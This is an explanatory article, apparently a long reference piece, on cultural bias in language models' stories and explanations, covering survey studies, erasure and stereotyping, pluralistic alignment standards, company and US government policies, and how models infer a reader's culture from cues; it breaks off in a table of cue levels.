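# Cultural Sensitivity in Stories and Explanations Written by Language Models

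## What a language model's cultural perspective is and where it comes from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People all over the world use these programs to write stories and explain things, often with very short requests. A request such as "write a story about a wedding" leaves the model to fill in many details that vary between cultures, including the couple's names, the food, and whether a priest, an imam, a registrar or nobody presides. The couple might have met at work or through their parents, and the story might treat a mother's opinion as touching or as meddling. The happy ending might show the couple driving off alone or their two families finally sitting down at one table.

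A model's *default perspective* is the culture whose names, examples and values it uses when the prompt doesn't specify one. This default comes from the model's training. A story about Emily and James, with a white dress and vows the couple wrote themselves, contains as many cultural choices as one about Amina and Yusuf and their nikah (the Muslim marriage contract), though a reader who grew up with the first kind of wedding may not notice them.

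Part of that perspective shows in *cultural markers*, the words that tie a text to a culture, such as a personal name, a dish, a place or a festival. Other parts are harder to identify, such as who gets to decide things, whose feelings the narrator follows and which behavior turns out well in the plot. *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) adds the question of whether a model writes about a culture as an insider or an outsider. For example, a story set in Jaipur that stops to explain what a sari is contains Indian markers but is written for foreign readers.

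### How training produces a default

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. That collection represents the world's people very unevenly. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists each language's share of a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English makes up about 45% of the snapshot. German has 134 million speakers and makes up 6%, Hindi has 609 million and makes up 0.19%, and Hausa has about 94 million and makes up 0.0027%.

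*WikiOriginQA* (2026) reports that models answered more accurately when a question drew on English articles or on knowledge that had spread into English, although the questions with no English article behind them may have been harder. But missing knowledge can't fully explain a model's default answers. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. A model answered "green" when the question named Japan, but not by default.

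The second stage is *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns to respond to requests the way people want. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and often continues with training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. The people who write the examples and rate the answers have their own backgrounds and tastes, so this stage can also form or shift a default. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) measured how far models put cultural norms ahead of a person's own preferences before and after this stage. Llama moved towards the person's preferences, Qwen did so slightly, and DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norms.

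### What the studies count as culture

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. At best, they described it broadly as a group's way of life. The papers instead used proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for culture. Demographic proxies identify the people being studied (for example, by country, language or religion), while semantic proxies identify the subject matter (for example, food, kinship terms or etiquette). A study of Indonesian festivals uses one of each. Region was the demographic proxy in 37 of the papers, language in 35, and both together in 17.

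*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a fairly typical working definition of culture as a group's shared way of life, with a material side (names, food, clothing, places of worship) and a non-material side (beliefs, values, customs). The wedding story needs both. The material side is much easier to count, which is probably one reason so much of the evidence concerns it.

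*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) observes that the "group" in such definitions is usually a country. Countries are convenient because surveys sample by country and a country's name fits in a prompt. But an Indian wedding may be a Sikh ceremony in a gurdwara, a Catholic mass in Goa or a nikah in Kerala, and a couple in Leicester may hold the same kinds of ceremony. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 of the field's standard test sets and objected that national categories hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences and overlook diasporas. One test set puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Language is no better as a substitute for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish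 may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

Anthropologists distinguish a thin description of a custom, which records what an outsider sees people do, from a thick one, which includes the participants' own account of why they do it. A country's name plus a list of its customs gives only a thin description, which also leaves out the participants' reasons. That omission matters more for stories than for quizzes, because characters need reasons for what they do.

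Country-level findings still have some value despite this, and AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several. But what the findings mean is limited. A model that "resembles Finland" has given answers close to the average of Finnish survey respondents, who differ a good deal among themselves.

### Survey answers and the Western default

The best-known evidence that models have a Western default comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), whose later version covers five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They took ten questions from two large international surveys of values, on matters such as respect for authority, the importance of God, and whether abortion can be justified. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one from survival values (economic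 and physical security first) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation, well-being) and the other from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being", placed its answers on this map, and measured the straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories.

One paper compared five language models with countries on two axes of cultural values. All five models were towards the self-expression end of one axis, close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and far from African and Islamic ones. On the traditional-secular axis, their positions varied with no trend over time. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5-turbo was nearest to Sweden. The paper also tested naming a country in the prompt as a remedy. This was good evidence about those models, but they are now outdated,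 and the test was in English and asked for a number on a scale, which is very different from asking for a story.

Newer survey tests show a similar but less consistent pattern. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a different questionnaire, about work, authority and leisure, and compared their answers with those of six countries. Five models, including GPT-5, came out nearest to the United States. GPT-4 came out nearest to Iran, and the United States was the only one of the six it did not resemble. On the map used by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4 had been closest to Australia. Australia was not among Luther and Brown's six countries, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a default that changes this much with the questionnaire and comparison countries is not very robust.

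The developer's home country doesn't fully determine a model's cultural perspective either. Luther and Brown found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were culturally further from China than any others they tested. But when Kan, He and colleagues (2026) compared Western and Chinese models directly in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, they found that the Western models put autonomy first and the Chinese models put harmony first.

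The most careful recent test suggests that a language model's default perspective matches its own estimates of American views much better than it matches Americans' actual views. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios, each a behaviour in a setting, such as laughing at a funeral. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's ratings, and then to rate the same scenarios with no society named. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the default ratings were compared with people's actual ratings, the United States ranked only between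 4th and 24th.

### The pull towards Japan

Questionnaires reveal a model's values but not which places it mentions when it can choose freely, and the results for places are different. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, at the University of the Basque Country and Cardiff University, wrote 1,320 open questions that named no country ("What traditional dances exist?", "What is the role of neighbors?") and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 questions. They asked eight models all of them and told the models to be brief and choose a place. Another model then extracted the countries from each answer, and it was right on 98% of the 264 items checked by hand.

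Most answers named a country where the language of the question is official, though the share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. By contrast, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) found that ChatGPT filled its answers to non-English questions with objects and ideas from English-speaking culture. The newer pattern may be less considerate than it looks, because a reader in Morocco gets little help from an answer that names Egypt, which accounted for 1,645 of the 7,325 mentions of Arabic-speaking countries in answers to Arabic questions.

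Excluding home countries, the same few countries recur in nearly every language. Five of the eight models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and one mentioned the two equally. In English, where the United States counts as a home country, Japan still came first, with 2,893 mentions to the United States' 2,028 across 10,560 questions. The United States overtook Japan on geography and economics, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

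To find out where the pull comes from, the researchers compared eight open models before and after instruction tuning, in English only. The tuned models named more countries on average but spread their mentions less evenly. News of the study instead presented the effect as a narrower range of countries.

| Average over eight open models, 1,320 questions each | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
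| Different countries named | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness (1 = all countries equally often) | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Answers with no identifiable place | 243 | 13 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that tuning concentrates answers on Japan and the United States. The evidence is strong for Japan but mixed for the United States. As the last row of the table shows, untuned models often failed to give a usable answer. Per hundred usable answers, mentions of Japan nearly doubled after tuning, from 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States hardly changed, from about 28 to 26. The average for the United States also combines opposite changes, a rise from 146 to 580 mentions in Mistral 7B and a fall from 606 to 386 in the largest Qwen model.

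For one model family, OLMo, the developers have published the intermediate versions, and the biggest jump came with supervised fine-tuning. OLMo-3-7B's mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 at that step, although that model too had given many unusable answers before fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have looked at the fine-tuning examples to see why.

The claim that models are "Western" is too simple as a description of which countries they mention. The language of the request matters most, and after that the most common choice is an East Asian country. Other open-ended tests give conflicting results. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that underspecified prompts led overwhelmingly to English-speaking cultures. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how much a model's answers changed when the user mentioned a nationality.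 The United States never produced the smallest change, though the margins of error were wide.

The claim holds up better for values, although the models' version of the West is partly invented. The two findings are compatible. A wedding story can be set in Kyoto, with the right food and robes, and still be about a bride who defies her parents to follow her heart. Counting the countries a model mentions therefore reveals little about whose idea of a good marriage its stories reflect.

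### Four ways to lose a reader

*Alienation* is a reader's sense that a text demeans or misstates people like them, or was not written with them in mind. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research in which conversational systems' lack of cultural awareness led to mistrust, and eventually some cultures' users stopped using them. A default perspective can alienate readers through stereotype, misrepresentation, erasure or sameness, which require different tests.

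A stereotype gives a character a trait because of the group the character belongs to, such as the dowry-obsessed Indian father or the shouting Italian grandmother. A reader from that group feels demeaned, especially when the same character appears in every story. Which stereotypes offend depends on where the reader lives. *JUBAKU* (2026) is a set of dialogues that Japanese annotators based on prejudices familiar in Japan, such as those about regional dialects, rank and traditional gender roles. Nine Japanese models picked the unbiased reply 23% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 91% for human annotators. The annotators had designed the dialogues to make models fail, so the 23% doesn't estimate everyday behaviour. But the same models did better on tests adapted from English, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

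*Misrepresentation* means a passage that people who know the culture judge wrong, implausible, clichéd or oversimplified. It overlaps with stereotype when the fault is a cliché, but it need not insult anyone. For example, a story might show an aunt scandalised by something that no aunt in that town would mind. Readers who notice will trust the rest of the story less, while readers from elsewhere will believe the mistake rather than feel alienated by it. Eriksson and colleagues found that models are poor at this sort of detail. For the average scenario, the correlation between the models' estimates and the real pattern of which societies object more was only 0.23 to 0.33. The estimates were more accurate for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behaviour such as talking.

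*Erasure* means leaving out a group, or its claim or contribution, so that a reader would not know it exists. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and six models had to pick a successful country and write about it. About 8% of the people chose an African country, but only one of the six models ever did. Most of the models' choices were Asian, which again doesn't fit well with a simple Western bias. The harm comes from many such essays together rather than from any one of them, because a Ghanaian student who uses these models for long enough may come to think that successful countries are all outside Africa.

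Sameness is the shrinking of real differences, whether between cultures or between people within one. It can affect plots as well as facts and opinions, and a story can have the right names and food but no characters the reader recognises. The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. A general avoidance of extreme ratings doesn't explain this, because within any one society the models spread their ratings more widely than the survey did. Training a model on cultural data can make matters worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that such training brought models closer to a target group's typical answers, but the variety of their answers collapsed. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) raises the same worry about the usual practice of scoring success by comparing averages, since a model can match a country's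 average perfectly by treating everyone in it as the same person.

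## Choosing a standard for including diverse perspectives

A developer who wants to avoid these failures must first decide what a good text would look like. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three standards. A model can show the range of reasonable views in one answer, adapt to a particular perspective, or match the spread of views in a population. Two papers by Rida Qadri and others at Google suggest a fourth standard, portraying each group in a way its members would recognise. A fifth is to use one neutral voice for everyone, as an encyclopedia tries to.

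Suppose someone types "write a children's story about a harvest festival" and nothing more.

| Standard | A story that would meet it |
|---|---|
| Range of views | Five classmates describe their families' festivals, and one of them has a family that doesn't celebrate any |
| Fit to the reader | Pongal, the Tamil harvest festival, for a child in Chennai; Chuseok for a child in Seoul |
| Spread of a population | Any of these, provided that a thousand such stories feature each festival about as often as people in the chosen population would |
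| Recognisable to members | One Pongal in one neighbourhood, with habits and disagreements that people from there would know |
| Neutral voice | An unnamed village brings in its crops and shares a meal, in the same words for every reader |

No single text can do all of this. A 600-word story about five festivals has about 120 words for each, which is room for a dish and a costume but not for much that a Tamil reader would recognise from home. A story for Tamil readers wouldn't explain why the family cheers when the pot of rice boils over, but a story for a child in Sweden would have to.

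### A range of views in one answer

Sorensen and colleagues call the first standard Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree. A model meets the standard when its response covers all the reasonable answers and no unreasonable ones. To find the reasonable answers, a developer could survey people, group similar replies, ask people which of these are reasonable, and drop any without a set level of support.

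The argument for including several perspectives is that a model that gives only one of several reasonable answers has chosen for the reader, perhaps because of a quirk of its training. Readers who see several answers have to think about them. Including several also seems practical, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the observation that long chatbot answers often contain a few perspectives already, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training even a single small model to include them.

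The usual worry is false balance, where a fringe claim gets as much room as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they add that the models of the time were bad at this. The support threshold can also exclude too much, since a small people's account of its own festival could fall below any threshold set for the whole population. Polling only that people would help, but then somebody has to decide who belongs to it.

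The standard suits explanations better than stories, because describing five festivals rarely makes a good story. A fiction writer can apply it better by keeping to one festival and giving the characters different views of it. For example, the grandmother might be there to worship and the uncle for the food, while a cousin would rather be at football practice.

### Fitting the answer to the reader

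The second standard is steerable pluralism. The developer or user supplies a question and an attribute, such as a culture, school of thought or value, and the model's answer must be consistent with that attribute. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as forms of steerable pluralism.

Sorensen and colleagues argue that users should be able to steer a model toward different perspectives, because a model that training has locked into one perspective is less useful to people who don't share it. For example, a teacher in Madurai who wants a story for a Tamil classroom shouldn't have to keep telling the model to leave out pumpkins.

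But broad attributes encourage stereotypes, since a model told to write for an Indian child may write for an imaginary average of India's communities. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of "flattening" and suggest testing attributes in combination (Tamil, Christian and urban, say) instead of one at a time. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a Tamil Christian in Chennai may still not care for festivals. Their suggestion is more convincing when readers have said what they want. In *implicit personalization*, the model guesses a reader's background and changes its answer to fit, so the guess itself can introduce a stereotype.

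Developers also have to decide what readers may ask for. A parent might want a story in which one caste cooks for another and nobody minds. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers will have to rule out some attributes, and that where they draw the line will be partly subjective.

### Matching a population

Under the third standard, distributional pluralism, a model that answers the same prompt many times should give each response about as often as people in a reference population would. If 2% of that population would write about Pongal when asked for a harvest story, about 2% of the model's stories should be about Pongal.

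Without a standard for including diverse perspectives, a model could give every reader a good story but give them all the same one. Tuning seems to make this more likely. Sorensen and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality, before and after tuning, and compared their answers with people's. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. The distance was larger after tuning in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For Google's Gemma 7B and Japanese respondents, for example, it rose from 0.33 to 0.51. These models are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is not much like telling a story, but the result agrees with Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' finding that tuned models spread their mentions of countries less evenly.

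The hard part of proportional representation is choosing the population. For a general chatbot, it could be everyone alive, everyone who speaks the language of the request, or the people who use the service, and each would give a different mix of, for example, festivals. Even after a population is chosen, nobody knows how often its members would give each response to most open-ended requests. Proportional representation also reproduces popular prejudices, and it gives a small group such a small share that most readers never come across it.

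Sorensen and colleagues respond to the concern about prejudice by suggesting that a developer could exclude unreasonable answers before matching the population. They don't recommend this standard for every use, and they warn that it may conflict with showing the full range of views. A rare but reasonable view would appear in every answer that shows the full range, but in very few answers if they match the population. For stories, the most usable part of the standard is probably that it assesses many answers together. A developer can check a thousand harvest stories for variety without knowing what the right percentages are.

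### Portraying a group as its members would recognise it

The fourth standard covers both whether a group appears and how it is portrayed. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) divides erasure into omission, where a culture is absent, and simplification, where it is present but one-dimensional.

To test for simplification, researchers had Google's PaLM describe 50 cities, and annotators marked the themes in 2,500 descriptions. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions least often mentioned culture were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to discuss the economy than descriptions of cities on any other continent. This was only a tendency, since about 21% of the African descriptions dealt with culture and 20% with the economy.

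Researchers tested for omission by asking PaLM 2 which city to visit for an interest such as art, history or a spiritual journey. None of the 280 answers named a city in West, East or Central Africa. Southern Asia came up in 9% of them, mainly for spiritual journeys, and about two-thirds of those mentions were of Varanasi.

Both models are years out of date, and the researchers concede that their annotators may not have known enough about such different places. Distinguishing omission from simplification is still useful, because a developer could fix the first without fixing the second. Ten more stories set in Lagos won't help much if all ten are about poverty. Omission is hard to judge in a single text. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that Qadri and colleagues identified it by ranking places or by setting a minimum rate of mention, such as 10%. Such a threshold makes sense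 for hundreds of answers, but not for a single harvest story, which has to leave out nearly everybody.

What it takes for members to recognise a portrayal is the subject of a second study. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. The participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, judged the images that a model produced from them, and then discussed the results in four-hour workshops. The researchers extend the anthropologists' distinction between thin and thick description to evaluation, so that a thick evaluation also asks what the visible details mean to the people portrayed. They sorted the participants' comments into five kinds:

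- **Incorrectness:** the model got a real object wrong, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness:** expected things were absent. One Sri Lankan saw no post offices, no railway stations and, for an island, no beaches.
- **Specificity:** the details belonged to a neighbouring group or to the country in general, such as a sari in the wrong regional style.
- **Coherence:** the parts didn't go together, or people did things that nobody does there, such as boating at a gurdwara.
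- **Connotation:** each detail was possible, but the whole suggested something unwelcome. In the Pakistani images every man had a beard, which participants took for a Western stereotype.

An outsider with a reference book could check for the first kind of fault, but the others need someone who has lived there, and even the participants sometimes couldn't explain a fault beyond saying that "there's a vibe". A Pongal story could have the right month, the right dish and the sugar cane by the door, and still contain a conversation that no family in that street would have. The best reason for the fourth standard is that it catches faults like this, which the other four can miss.

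Thick evaluation is also expensive and hard to scale, since nobody can hold a four-hour workshop for every story a chatbot writes. Qadri and colleagues accept this and argue that it reveals the limits of scale as a goal. They would keep thin tests for things like landmarks and use thick ones for social meaning. That is fair, but it doesn't help a developer with a limited budget choose which stories to bring to a workshop. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) instead proposes using language models to help produce thick descriptions in large numbers. However, the models can help only as far as they already have insiders' knowledge, and Eriksson and colleagues' results on everyday norms aren't encouraging. Qadri and colleagues also leave open how their method should change for text.

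### Who speaks for the group

Members of a group don't necessarily know each other's customs. In the Pakistani workshop, a participant from Skardu described Nauroz, the spring new year, as ten days of celebration with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. A second knew it as a gathering with music and sports. A third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. Similarly, an Indian participant said that Ganesh Chaturthi is enormous in Mumbai but seemed smaller in Bangalore, where some families celebrate it quietly at home.

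Community members may also want different things from a portrayal. When a model kept drawing Pakistani women in traditional clothes, one participant defended the images as showing the culture and not "a small minority of women". Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society. A third said that officials and ambassadors would want a whitewashed Pakistan, while the people in the room wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in. A woman from Kashmir objected to an outsider's idea of diversity, because adding women in hijabs might diversify pictures of other places but only repeated the majority in Kashmir. She wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and non-Muslim women too.

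So whoever selects the judges influences the results. For these workshops, local research partners recruited participants through institutions, earlier studies and their professional networks, and looked for people on different sides of the divisions that matter locally. This is better than asking anonymous annotators on another continent, but 11 people don't represent Pakistan as a whole, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

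Once the judges have given their ratings, the developer has to combine them. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this, in which a setting α controls how much extra weight the lowest ratings get. The developer raises each rating to the power 1 − α, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/(1 − α). At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest single rating.

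Suppose ten Tamil readers rate two Pongal stories out of ten. Nine give the first story a 9, and one, who finds it demeaning, gives it a 1. All ten give the second story a 7. By the ordinary average, the first story wins, 8.2 to 7. At α = 2, which gives low ratings more weight, it loses, 5 to 7, and if only the unhappiest reader counts, it loses 1 to 7. A developer can't work out the right α from the arithmetic. Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rule can tyrannise a minority, and that different people's ratings may not be comparable. But to choose α, the developer has to state how much one reader's humiliation weighs against nine readers' pleasure, a judgment that stays implicit in an ordinary average.

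A standard for including diverse perspectives is hardest to apply to people who reject a custom of their own group. In parts of Tamil Nadu, Pongal includes jallikattu, in which young men try to hold on to a charging bull. Many Tamils defend it as heritage, and others oppose it as cruelty. A picture has to show the bull or leave it out, but a story can include an aunt who refuses to watch. If every Tamil character in every story loves jallikattu, a Tamil child who hates it may conclude that something is wrong with her.

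A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If its values lean towards self-expression, it may make the dissenter the heroine every time and treat each festival as an obstacle for a sensible child to overcome. Members who keep the custom would then have a legitimate complaint too. A writer can include the dissenting aunt without making the plot prove her right.

### Whether a neutral voice is possible

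A single neutral voice may look attractive because the model doesn't have to guess who is reading, nobody gets an odder answer because of their name, and an auditor has only one behaviour to check. For a public body that serves people of every party and faith, treating everyone alike may matter more than making each person feel at home.

Even a story about an unnamed village has a cultural setting, though, because the villagers have to harvest something at some time of year. Pumpkins and falling leaves put them in a temperate northern autumn, while the harvest festival Pongal falls in January. Whether they thank God, the sun or only each other is a choice about religion. Qadri and colleagues make the general point in their workshop study that what should appear when someone asks for "Indian" or "American" always depends on culture and context. The default ratings in Eriksson and colleagues'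 study also suggest that a developer who asks for no particular voice will still tend to get a specific one.

Sorensen and colleagues say their first standard may never be completely neutral but can still be fairer than the alternative. A neutral voice can be defended in the same way if neutrality means fairness between the sides of a dispute. For example, a model can usefully explain the dispute over jallikattu in terms that both sides would accept. But few of the choices in a children's story involve such disputes, and taking out the names and dishes mostly leaves the default perspective in place without the details that identify it.

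A developer can also apply different standards to different tasks. Showing the range of views suits an explanation of a dispute, while a single story is better judged by whether members of the culture would recognize the portrayal. The developer should check for variety across a large batch of stories, and a reader who asks for a story about a particular festival should get one.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government ask for

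OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes in the 18 August 2026 update covered teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in questions, and clarity about what a model can do, but not culture.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small number of hard rules that bind everyone. The rest are defaults, which the company describes as best guesses for when nobody has stated a preference. The model may adapt its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. A request written in Tamil might therefore justify a different style, but not a different history of a festival. Users can also ask for a particular point of view, such as a devout grandmother's. *On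 OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two rules from the February 2025 version that reflect the same division: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

Companies that build products on the model can steer it as well. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) bars the model from quietly applying instructions that materially change an answer in a way that misleads the user, unless those instructions are explicitly confidential. A religious publisher could presumably have the model end every harvest story with a prayer, as long as the model didn't claim, if a child asked, that everyone celebrates that way.

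The document sets out aims that OpenAI's models don't always meet. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had run pilot studies to help shape the document with the views of about 1,000 people, who were not yet broadly representative.

Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict procedures for the company's model, Claude, and accept that this makes its behaviour less predictable. They want Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to meet standards that users would not think to mention, and to respect people's decisions about their own lives. A parent who asks in Tamil for a harvest story probably has such expectations, which gives Claude a reason to choose Pongal without being asked. Askell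 and colleagues also put ethical conduct, including avoiding harm, above helpfulness when the two conflict, so a user's wish for a demeaning portrait would not by itself decide whether Claude writes one.

The US rules began with President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04, 2025) quotes the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Google's Gemini had lacked historical accuracy in 2024, when it drew some historical figures with the wrong ethnicity. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan or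 ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

These principles cover only the models that federal agencies buy, so they do not apply to a story that a parent generates on a phone. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

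The rules have since become more concrete. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* gave its contracting officers a clause to put into AI contracts. Unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective, the system must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias. Where feasible, they must use pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether a school is Baptist or Muslim. They must also recheck compliance every year and correct material bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

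Neither the budget office nor the Energy Department defines "ideology" in these documents. An official might therefore object that a contractor is being ideological by instructing a model to vary the festivals in its stories, even if the contractor considers this a matter of accuracy. The requirement to test for demographic bias gives the contractor some support, because a model that never wrote about Muslim families ought to do badly on such a test.

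OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all value truthfulness, and all allow users to ask for a particular perspective. They give much less guidance on a request for a festival story that doesn't name the festival. Neither Thanksgiving nor Pongal is a partisan subject, and a model could choose Thanksgiving every time without any single answer being objectionable. The developer therefore has to decide how much variety to require. The developer also has to decide whose opinion of the Pongal stories counts, because the reporting channels in the US rules are for the system's users, who may never have seen Pongal celebrated.

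## Finding out the reader's cultural background

A model needs information about the reader to fit a story to them, but most requests contain few clues. Suppose a parent types "write a bedtime story about a family getting ready for the holidays". An American parent probably means late December, with Christmas or Hanukkah. A British parent may mean packing for a sunny trip during the school holidays. A Muslim parent in either country may want a story about Eid.

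The model can ask the parent which holiday to write about. It can infer the answer from *cultural cues*, which are any details in the conversation that suggest the user's background, such as a name, a shop or the format of a phone number. Or it can assume nothing and write what it would write for anybody.

Most of the research concerns inference and the implicit personalization that follows from it. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, while "colour" would suggest black and white. A model that assumed nothing could give both answers in one sentence. This would be harder with the bedtime story, which can't easily be about Christmas, Eid and a two-week holiday in Spain all at once.

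To find out whether models do this, Jin and colleagues collected 1,650 questions, half factual and half about opinions, and wrote each in both American and British wording ("metro" or "tube", for example). All seven models they tested, including GPT-4, gave significantly different answers to the two versions. The test measured how much the answers differed, but not whether British users got answers that suited them better.

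### What each cue is worth

The language of a conversation is a strong cue to the reader's country when few countries share that language. In a side experiment for *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Yisong Miao, Jian Zhu and Vered Shwartz translated 63 English conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. A Qwen model then easily identified the intended country, even when the conversation contained no other cue. But the intended countries were South Korea, France and Brazil, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could recognize French speakers from Senegal or Portuguese speakers from Portugal. English is a much weaker cue, apart from details such as spelling.

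A model may see a person's name because the user types it, a CV contains it or a chatbot's memory feature has stored it. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that models made strong assumptions about the user's culture when they gave suggestions. Many names belong to several countries. Maria is common in Lisbon, Athens and Manila, so a model that always connects it with one of them will be wrong about most people called Maria. Pawar and colleagues call the results misattribution and flattening. People also get names through marriage, adoption or a parent's taste in films. *Name of Thrones* reports that models gave East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, higher status when they had Western first names.

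Shops, postal codes and phone numbers mostly show where a person lives now, so they are good evidence of which currency and temperature units to use, but poor evidence of the person's religion or the festivals they grew up with.

Hobbies and other topics are the weakest cues, since people from any background can like them, but models still react to them. In one of Miao and colleagues' conversations, the user asks about a clock in a photograph, and the model has to choose a time of day. Qwen answered "morning" by default. It gave the same answer when the user was called Wei Zhang and mentioned table tennis, but answered "afternoon" when the user was called Michael and mentioned basketball.

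A statement such as "I am from Brazil" is the best evidence of a user's cultural background, but it doesn't show what the user wants done with the information. Someone may mention being Brazilian to explain a spelling mistake and not want a carnival in the story.

### Recognising a country and acting on it

Miao and colleagues' main experiment measures how well models guess a user's country from cues and how well they use that guess. Their dataset, CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), contains 4,992 short conversations between a user and a chatbot about 172 images. The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each conversation ends with a question about the image, such as what temperature a thermometer shows or how much a chair costs.

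The researchers chose units of measurement and currency because these are standard within a country, so the questions have right answers. They left the British out of the questions about distance and room size, since Britain mixes miles and metres. They also added questions with no right answer, about whether a given hour is "afternoon" or "evening" and whether a basket contains "some" eggs or "half".

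Every conversation comes in six versions, which reveal more and more about the user.

| Level of cue | What the model sees, for a French user |
|---|---|
| None | Only the final question |
| Neutral | A conversation with vague phrases such as "an online platform" where the cues would be |
| One implicit cue | The conversation up to a mention of the shop Fnac, then the question |
| Two implicit cues | The conversation up to a French phone number as well, then the question |
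| Full implicit | Both cues, and the rest of the conversation |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

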